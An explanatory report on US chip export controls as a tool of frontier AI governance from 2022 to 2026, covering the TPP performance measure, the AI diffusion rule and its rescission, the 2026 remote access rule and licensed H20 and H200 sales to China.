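# US chip export controls as a tool of frontier AI governance, 2025–2026

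## How chip export controls work and why they bear on AI governance

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for products with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has applied them to the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, mainly to keep the best ones out of China.

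Chip export controls bear on AI governance because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) requires very large amounts of computing power, or compute. The controls have also remained in force after other federal rules on AI ended. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts that a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute, and that a new order revoked that order in January 2025.

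### The chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. Developers of the most advanced models now typically use tens of thousands of these chips, linked together in large data centers.

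Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory, so both rely on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing. TSMC prints the finest patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data center GPU design at over 90 percent. It also reports that TSMC held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. These figures are several years old.

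A government that wants to restrict AI chips needs a handful of companies to comply, and a buyer who loses access has few other suppliers. New suppliers do not appear quickly. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require export licenses for chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company, even if the chips never enter the United States. The rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product.

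### How BIS measures a chip

To separate controlled chips from the rest, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts this step as two operations. Manufacturers' published figures, in trillions of operations per second, usually include the doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the published figure by the bit length.

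Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 does about twice as many operations a second, so its TPP is the same.

The National Law Review lists approximate values for the chips most often discussed in the policy debate. The main control threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800.

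| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

Total processing performance (TPP) omits memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory considerably faster, which matters a good deal when a chip is running a large model.

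### From classification to penalty

Suppose an American server maker receives an order from abroad for 1,000 H100s.

The first step is to classify the goods. The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. A chip belongs to the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density (roughly, TPP per square millimeter of chip) is at least 5.92. The H100 is in this tier on TPP alone. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Products not designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming cards, are excluded from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

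Whether a sale needs a license also depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The buyer's ownership matters as well as its location, so a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing needs a license, just as a sale to the parent would. The seller must also check the Entity List, which names organizations that the government has reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or pose a significant risk of, activities against US national security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

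If a sale needs a license, the seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total TPP of the goods, which is about 15.8 million for 1,000 H100s. BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. This creates a lot of paperwork. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Edition* of January 2025, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim said a company building data centers in the United Arab Emirates needed a separate license for every shipment.

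BIS and other agencies then judge the application under a published review policy. A license is normally granted under a presumption of approval and refused under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review presumes neither outcome. For China the policy was a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter must meet conditions on American supply, customer screening and independent testing. AMD's MI325X is 81 points under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200 is far above it, so a Chinese order for B200s still faces a presumption of denial.

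The review policy also affects whether companies apply. BIS expected the 2026 change to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a seller who willfully ships without a required license can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can bar a company from exporting. Others who knowingly deal in goods exported without a required license also violate the regulations.

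It is less clear how often the penalties are enforced. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that BIS has quite limited capacity for enforcement, and that checking data centers is very hard without knowing where they all are.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The present system began with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which started to take effect on October 7, 2022. It created the classifications 3A090 and 4A090, required licenses to send those items to China, and put most applications under a presumption of denial. It added controls on chipmaking equipment, on parts for Chinese supercomputers, and on Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. It also widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense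 Technology and the surveillance companies Megvii and Dahua. BIS estimated that the new chip license requirements would add 1,600 applications a year.

BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and track its own citizens. Older controls had depended on whether the seller knew of a forbidden use. BIS considered that test too weak for China, where the government works to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a seller often cannot tell what a product is for. This is the case for controlling a type of chip for a whole country rather than checking buyers one at a time.

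A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the chip thresholds. The 2022 test had counted both processing power and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had brought out versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but had little change in raw processing power. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The new rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). It added performance density to keep buyers from combining many small chips to match a few large ones. For some less powerful chips, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of seeking a license.

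The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had evidence that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, so its 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would presume approval for these countries unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. In December 2024, BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide.

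The stated purpose was again to hold back China's military. But the 2023 rule singles out frontier AI models as a danger because they could aid weapons design, cyberattacks and wartime command.

### The compute governance argument

Researchers who worry about advanced AI became interested in chips for a different reason. They were looking for a part of AI development that a government could realistically oversee. The classic argument for choosing chips is a 2024 paper by Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions.

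They start from the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can easily copy them and a government can't take them back. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Compute comes from physical objects, and the authors find four properties that make it practical to control.

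- Large-scale computing is hard to hide. The data centers that train leading models draw enormous amounts of power, and the authors cite an estimate that only around 140 sites of the largest class existed in 2023.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and computing time that one user takes is not available to another.
- Chips can be counted, and their speed, memory and connections have known specifications. Talent, by contrast, is very hard to measure.
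- The supply runs through the few firms described above.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only how people use the most dangerous models, as governments usually do with products, would come too late. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, but running a single copy takes far less, so a thief who steals a finished model can run it out of regulators' sight. Oversight therefore has to begin during development, when compute is the input regulators can best observe.

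The paper describes three ways governments could use compute to govern AI: they could see who is developing what, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules against reckless developers. Export controls mainly do the second. From a license, BIS learns where chips are supposed to go, but not what anyone later computes on them. The controls also do not apply to American developers, since a chip in a US data center has not been exported, as the National Law Review points out. The paper gives good reason to think that compute can be governed, but it does not settle whether withholding compute from China makes AI safer. It prescribes no specific policy, and its authors say they disagree widely about which of the measures they describe would be desirable.

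### Known limits

The most commonly raised limit of export controls is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new technique halves the compute needed, a company with 5,000 chips can train a model that used to take 10,000. Controls are therefore better suited to delaying a capability than to denying it permanently. They may still preserve a gap at the frontier, because a developer with more chips can use the new technique too.

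Some dangerous systems need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialized military AI, which is a problem for controls with a military purpose. They also expect compute controls to work less well on small deployments, especially once a developer has released a model for anyone to download.

Ansari adds that distributed training makes a developer harder to spot because it spreads one training run over several sites or providers. He also observes that export controls assume, but do not provide, the ability to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when it moves to a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power.

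The chip supply chain may not stay concentrated. Ansari argues that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is already narrowing. The controls may shorten it, since a country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. Sastry and colleagues list this incentive, which they call decoupling, among the risks of governing AI through compute.

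## The AI diffusion rule, its rescission and the 2026 rule on rented computing power

At the end of 2024, the chip controls covered China, Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, and a limited group of other countries. Buyers in most of the world needed no license. It was unclear whether a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and capped the amount of compute in most countries, but BIS never enforced it. The remote access rule of November 2026 removed the caps from the regulations and instead targets data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

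### Three tiers of countries

The diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), started with a license requirement for every export of a chip in the upper control tier (3A090.a) and relaxed it depending on where the buyer and its headquarters were. It grouped countries into three tiers.

- The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies located and headquartered there could buy without a license once they had signed a certification.
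- The middle tier was most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore. National caps applied here.
- The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule left the existing strict controls on them in place.

Under the certification, top-tier buyers needed permission from BIS to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or to rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

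BIS capped each middle-tier country at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. It would presume approval of license applications until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

Small orders needed no license. Any one customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year if it certified to the seller that it was within the limit and the seller passed the certification to BIS. The seller had to ship directly to the customer, not through a distributor. These orders would not have counted toward a national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

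A university in Chile could have bought 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, under the small-order exemption. A Polish company would have needed a license to buy 5,000, and the order would have used about a tenth of Poland's cap.

### Validated end users

Large data centers in the middle tier needed another way to get chips. Since October 2024, BIS had run a program that let it approve a data center in advance as a "validated end user", which could then receive chips without a license for each shipment. The diffusion rule split this program in two.

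Companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for universal status, a single authorization to build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau, provided they notified BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. In return, they could put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one.

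Companies from the middle tier were also eligible for national status. Each approved company had a ceiling in each country where it operated. The ceiling rose over time, and chips bought under it did not count toward the national cap. BIS set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

In H100s, the limits come to roughly the following.

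| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

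By 2027, a single validated company could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all the ordinary license holders there combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted this difference to encourage companies to seek validated status, because it came with security conditions. Applicants had to go through a review by several agencies, disclose their business and corporate ties to governments and militaries in the embargoed countries, and certify that they would follow security guidelines attached to the regulations. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed the status.

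### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also introduced the first US export control on AI models themselves. It applied to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and can more easily remove its built-in safeguards.

A new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as a proxy for what a model can do and wrote that it would consider better measures if they appeared. Its experts judged that models at this scale would make it significantly easier to do things such as develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks.

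Exporting such weights outside the top tier would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a single leak could be permanent because weights are easy to copy. But companies headquartered in the top tier could have stored weights in any country outside the embargoed group if they adopted specified security measures, which BIS set to take effect on January 15, 2026. With these measures in place, an American developer could have run its best model in a data center in Brazil. The rule did not restrict customers abroad from using models through apps and programming interfaces.

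A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Kenyan company.

Published models were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a stronger open model appeared, even if its developer was Chinese.

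### The case for the rule and the objections

The immediate problem was still that Chinese companies could get access to chips through other countries. In a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said some of it was for American cloud companies but much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms. With a worldwide license requirement, BIS would have known where such clusters were going before anyone built them.

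The Bureau of Industry and Security gave another reason for the diffusion rule that had little to do with China. If the most advanced models and largest clusters spread in stages, the government would have time to understand the risks of each new generation, and developers could work on safety measures before the technology was widespread. Sastry and colleagues make a similar argument for compute governance, but it is unusual in an export rule.

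Chip companies, cloud companies and governments in the middle tier opposed the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule would reduce dozens of countries to second-tier status. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods and companies move freely among all 27.

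Nvidia and AMD stood to lose sales under the rule. The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the near term, because few other companies could supply comparable chips in quantity in 2025. It is more plausible over a longer period, because foreign customers would help Chinese chipmakers grow. The complaint about allies is harder to answer, because the rule depended on other governments' help to prevent diversion but imposed caps on many friendly ones.

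### Eighteen months without a replacement

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of its requirements. Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. He also promised a replacement.

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* sets them out:

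- Using advanced chips designed or made in China, including Huawei's Ascend chips, risks violating US export rules. Companies should confirm with the supplier that it had every authorization it needed.
- Supplying chips to a data center that trains AI models for companies from China or another embargoed country is a red flag, a warning sign that the seller must look into. The concern is that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trains models for such uses could end up on the Entity List.
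- Sellers should take specified precautions against diversion. According to the National Law Review, this guidance directed sellers to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, which caused confusion. It had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

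BIS answered more than a year later, in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that the 2023 requirement still applied (summarized in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). A careful exporter would have kept applying for licenses in the meantime, but one that wanted to sell could claim for a year that the law was unclear.

BIS changed some individual controls during this period. Besides the new review policy for China, it issued a rule in July that gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there license-free access to advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But BIS did not replace the worldwide framework, and it did not formally remove the diffusion rule until it issued the remote access rule of November 16, 2026.

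### Whether Chinese companies could rent chips

A company that rents computing power from a provider receives the results of its computations but not the chips. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited across cloud computing.

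The 2023 rule made it less clear whether the controls covered rented chips. It required a license for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Malaysian data center that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was arguably buying them for that company, but the rule did not make this explicit. According to the National Law Review, Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent chips they could not buy, and data centers were built in neighboring countries to serve them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

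The diffusion rule would have indirectly limited the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. Top-tier buyers would have had to certify that they would not rent out frontier-scale computing power to outsiders, and a Chinese company that trained a large closed model on rented chips would have needed a license to transfer its weights to China. Both restrictions were dropped in May 2025. The guidance on red flags remained, but it concerned military and weapons uses, and ByteDance uses chips mostly for other purposes.

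The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the matter by statute, but the bill has not become law, and BIS then acted without it.

### The worldwide test

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026. Its announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd because BIS is part of the Commerce Department. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump had acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over a delay in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

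The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for November 19. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same date. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so it may still revise the text.

The main provision, new section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips or servers to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A company whose ultimate parent is in one of these places counts too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability,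 so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking obvious questions.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 B200 chips at about 36,000 TPP each, or about 2.6 million in all. Four racks total about 10.4 million and five about 13 million, so the fifth rack triggers the license requirement.

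Section 744.24 sets its threshold far below the level of frontier training, so it also covers companies that run models for their users or train smaller ones. 758 H100s running without pause at their full rated 16-bit speed would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have let any one middle-tier customer buy each year without a license, although the older figure counted chips shipped in a year and the new one counts computing power available to restricted companies.

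Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep a company under the threshold. BIS adds together the capacity that restricted companies use at "linked data centers", which share resources or balance workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, BIS counts their combined 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold.

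The law firms' guidance leaves some doubt about whether an operator should add its customers' computing power together. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but no single customer comes near the threshold. An operator in this position would be wise to ask BIS.

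BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply. The only exemption is for computing power used solely for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exemption should help ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations. But Katten found that it is inconsistent with the rule's preamble, under which data centers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

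### Checks on the customer's customers

Under the new rule, a chip seller is expected to find out who rents the chips in the data center it supplies. It must collect information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

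The license requirement also depends on whom the computing power is used for, not only on who signs the rental contract. If a Singapore firm with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a client in Shanghai, the computing power counts as provided for the Chinese client, and the requirement applies.

The duty also continues after delivery. If a data center starts out with European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn buyers of this. WilmerHale points out that the operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. The rule makes no exception here for operators headquartered in the United States. US chips built into a foreign-made server are still controlled.

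Data centers that already provide such computing power have a 90-day transition starting November 19, so they must obtain a license by about February 17, 2027, to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the transition applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, which BIS does not define, although the 12 million TPP threshold is the natural reading.

Below that threshold, the 2023 rule can still apply. BIS now reads it to cover any data center where a company from an embargoed country buys the chips or is the main remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of the total compute. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, it uses only 9.5 million TPP, but the supplier still needs a license because the company is the main user.

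### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS says the 2023 rule always meant what it now reads it to mean, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to come forward. The National Law Review calls this retroactive. A company accused over a 2024 rental deal would have good arguments in its defense, since BIS had itself advised that computing services fell outside its regulations. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS could already control those services.

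The legal case for section 744.24 is somewhat better because the section applies to future conduct and is based on control of the chips. BIS argues that a data center changes the end use of its hardware when it begins to serve restricted companies on this scale, and that this change counts as a transfer within the country, which BIS can license. WilmerHale still finds it unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. It singles out the 90-day licenses for existing services, for which BIS does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift.

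### Five countries, foreign foundries and data centers at home

Separately from the worldwide test, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. It reviews applications case by case and weighs how well each country runs its export controls and how much it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

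This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the start of the next month. The report covers the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without a license, while its local competitors have to apply. But it too needs permission under section 744.24 before renting more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company.

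The rule also tightens control over chips that Chinese companies design and have made at foundries abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are data center chips, and it has removed some of the ways a foundry can show otherwise when the designer is from China, one of the five newly licensed countries or a country in several other groups. In those cases, the designer generally needs BIS approval or authorization.

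The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent computing power from an American data center without a license under this rule, even if renting the same amount in Malaysia or Germany would require one. BIS can observe a domestic data center more easily than a foreign one, but the Chinese customer gets the same use of the chips. The diffusion rule would have narrowed this gap for the largest models, because moving the finished weights from the United States to China would have counted as an export.

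### The two rules compared

| | AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Remote access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers of advanced chips in every country, sorted into three tiers | Suppliers and foreign data centers serving companies from China and other embargoed countries; most buyers in five further countries |
| What triggers a license | Any export of an advanced chip, unless an exemption applied | Knowledge that a data center provides those companies with more than 12 million TPP; any shipment to the five countries, unless exempt |
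| Main exemptions | Certified top-tier companies; 26.9 million TPP a year per customer; validated end users | Commercial recommender systems; in the five countries, recipients headquartered in the United States |
| Limits on quantity | National caps, ceilings for each company and limits on location | None |
| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | No control |
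| Security standards | A condition of validated status and of storing controlled weights abroad | No general standard; checks on who the customers are |

The remote access rule covers some of what a license application leaves out by requiring suppliers to find out who rents the chips and, in some cases, whose models a customer is training. These checks are meant to identify companies from embargoed countries, and the rule does not require anyone to find out whether a model is dangerous.

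For AI governance, the removal of the provisions on weights and security is the larger change. A&O Shearman lists the weights control and the validated end-user program for data centers among the parts that BIS revoked, although the program was older than the diffusion rule. It is uncertain how much protection was lost, because BIS never enforced the weights control, which would not have required an American developer to secure weights kept at home. But the control would have set conditions on how that developer stored its most capable models abroad, whoever its customers were. Under the present rules, a data center in Poland with no customers from embargoed countries can install as many advanced chips as it can buy, and BIS sets no standard for protecting the chips or the models that run on them.

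## Licensed chip sales to China

The Trump administration mostly loosened the limits on the chips Chinese companies could buy in the year and a half before the remote access rule, which restricts the chips they can rent. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to license the much more powerful H200 in return for a payment to the government.

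By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Few of them seem to have entered mainland China by November, mainly because the Chinese government limited imports.

### The H20 and the first revenue share

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023. It has roughly a sixth of the H200's computing power but is good at inference, which means running a trained model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* explains that the weaker chip still worried officials because AI systems that reason at length or carry out tasks for a user depend on inference.

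In April 2025, the administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, which stopped H20 sales there. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and AMD estimated that the measure could cost it about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

The administration reversed itself within three months. On July 14, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant H20 licenses, and AMD reported similar assurances the next day. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) connects the reversal to trade talks in which Washington wanted China to sell more rare-earth minerals. US negotiators had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that it had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

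The government restricted a chip on security grounds and then gave up the restriction in exchange for minerals. That is a reason to worry for anyone who wants export controls to serve a lasting security or safety purpose.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Permission to sell did not quickly lead to sales. That autumn, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had some MI308 licenses but had left the chip out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter (TweakTown, *AMD gets export licenses approval for China-specific Instinct MI308 GPUs*, 2025).

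### The decision to allow the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips and AMD could sell MI325X chips to China for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for months, and Trump had recently met China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

The White House reportedly had a more specific reason as well. In a December letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a news report that officials had studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 computing system and concluded that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The officials also reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei could already offer equivalent systems in large numbers, refusing to sell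 the H200 would cost Nvidia money without holding China back much.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Huawei needed 384 of its chips in CloudMatrix to match the 72 Nvidia chips in the NVL72. The committee called this an attempt to get around US controls by connecting ever more of the less capable chips. This approach works only if Huawei can manufacture enough of them, so the White House's reasoning depended heavily on the production forecast.

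The administration also argued that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia once asked to sell Blackwell chips to China too, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

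### The terms of the January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into its regulations on January 15, 2026, by switching to case-by-case review for chips below the limits given earlier. The H200's TPP and memory bandwidth are each about three-quarters of the limit.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS considers an application to export H200s to a ByteDance data center in Beijing on its merits, but still presumes denial if a ByteDance subsidiary wants the same chips in Malaysia. It also presumes denial for chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China.

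To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that it meets conditions set out by the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule measures both amounts in TPP, from the date the chip first shipped to American customers.
- **American supply.** The exports may not delay any US customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for US customers.
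- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample that it picks from the batch. It confirms the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds.
- **Military use.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programs, or to organizations on the Entity List. None of these may use the chips remotely either.
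- **Customer checks.** The exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security. It must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Model weights.** If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that no one will pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.

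If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers since launch, the cap would have let it export 500,000 to China. Because the count starts at launch, the cap can allow exports even after American customers have switched to newer chips. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

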